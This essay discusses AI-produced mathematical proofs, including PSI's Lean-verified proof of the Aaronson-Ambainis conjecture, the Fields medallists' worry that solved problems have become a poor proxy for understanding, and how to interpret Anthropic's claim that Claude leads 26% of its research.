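The influence of a bit is the square of how much f changes when you flip that bit, averaged over all possible strings. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02, and the same is true of x₂.

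The ordinary computer reads the most influential bit first. If x₄ is 0, f must be between 0.1 and 0.4, and if x₄ is 1, f must be between 0.6 and 0.9, so reading this one bit removes most of the uncertainty. The computer continues in this way until f hardly varies. The method could fail if a polynomial's variation were spread so thinly over thousands of bits that none was worth reading, but the conjecture rules this out. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that PSI's proof guarantees a bit with an influence of at least about 1/d⁶ for any polynomial of degree d whose variance isn't tiny.

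A program called Lean checked every step of the proof. This is much stronger evidence than passing software tests, because it covers the whole argument. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) explains that a human reader still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the same as the published conjecture. Lean also didn't check PSI's written paper, which includes a theorem that relies on other researchers' work that nobody had put into Lean.

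Four researchers from Stanford and MIT filled much of this gap by reading the proof and writing their own explanation of it. They were well placed to find a mistake because they had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't yet understood the proof when he wrote about it, but he believed it because of the Lean certificate and the experts' reading. He had reason to be careful, because in 2019 he had written about an earlier attempt that turned out to be wrong.

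PSI's system took three days to prove the theorem, which would be worth just as much if the proof had taken three minutes or three years. The time is interesting to someone who wants to know what AI can do or how much the next proof will cost, but a quantum computing researcher can ignore it.

The theorem's value is also narrower than some people thought. It rules out a kind of speedup that most experts already doubted, and has no effect on using quantum computers to factor large numbers or simulate chemistry. One computer scientist nevertheless told his 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Researchers now know that this kind of speedup is impossible and can spend their time on other approaches.

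### Solved problems as a proxy

Two months before PSI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued that even a correct proof can be the wrong thing to count. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They thought AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

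The declaration came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the work as an 88-hour effort by thousands of agents.

The medallists' argument applies Goodhart's law. In the past, solving a famous problem almost always took a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until it reached textbooks. The number of famous problems solved was therefore a fair guide to how much mathematicians had learned. It is now a worse guide, because an AI system can produce a correct proof without any person learning the idea. The medallists also worried that hurried announcements fail to credit earlier work, and that students could lose the training they get from working on problems.

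OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October 2026 gives the argument some support. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. One settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for many years. The proof had a Lean certificate, but she found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it.

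The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a more extreme case. The hypothesis concerns how closely the prime numbers follow a simple statistical pattern, and the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. He also notes that AI had already proved a weaker version with most of the same consequences for number theory. Much of what the full proof adds must therefore lie in its ideas, which nobody has yet extracted, and for mathematicians the proof's length is mostly an obstacle to doing so.

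Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two good replies. Timothy Nguyen is a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in the matter. He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. Some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are too long for anyone to absorb completely. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results. But he pointed out that universities had for decades rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they published, and he thought it strange to blame machines for getting good at producing what universities reward. Kerr had made a similar complaint about universities.

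The medallists seem right that a solved problem is now weaker evidence of understanding. But the answer can be useful on its own, as it is for anyone deciding which quantum algorithms to look for. People can also come to understand the proof later, and PSI made this easier by letting experts see it before announcing it. Anyone who counts the problems that AI has solved could also count how many of the proofs an independent mathematician can explain. The second count would lag behind the first, so it would be unfair to judge a proof in its first week by whether a mathematician can explain it.

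### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research AI does. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. This is Anthropic's estimate for August 2026, when people still supervised the work, and it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The estimate for February was under 1%.

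The ratings are a reason for caution, because AI judges greatly overestimated how many freelance projects a client would accept. Even if the 26% is exactly right, it is a share of activity, and the same share could go with very different amounts of research.

Suppose that a laboratory used to complete 100 projects a month, all led by people.

| What happens next | Led by people | Led by Claude | Claude's share | Total |
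|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude takes over some projects | 74 | 26 | 26% | 100 |
| Claude adds projects to the existing ones | 100 | 35 | 26% | 135 |
| People spend much of their time supervising Claude | 60 | 21 | 26% | 81 |

The laboratory does the same amount of research in the first case, 35% more in the second and 19% less in the third, though in the first case its researchers may have time for something better. The total could mislead too, because Claude's extra 35 projects might be ones that nobody had previously thought worth doing.

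An AI's share of code is even easier to raise. If an engineer who writes 1,000 lines a month gets Claude to write another 9,000, Claude's share is 90% and the code per engineer has grown tenfold, whether or not the program is any better. Anthropic reports both kinds of figure about itself, and they are good evidence that its staff rely heavily on Claude. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also suggests that their research methods are changing quickly.

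To measure progress, Anthropic would need to look at what the research achieves. For example, it could ask how long its researchers take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, and how long they would have taken without Claude. Nobody can observe the second figure, but Anthropic could estimate it by randomly choosing some projects to do without AI, as METR did. Its researchers might well refuse to work on those projects.
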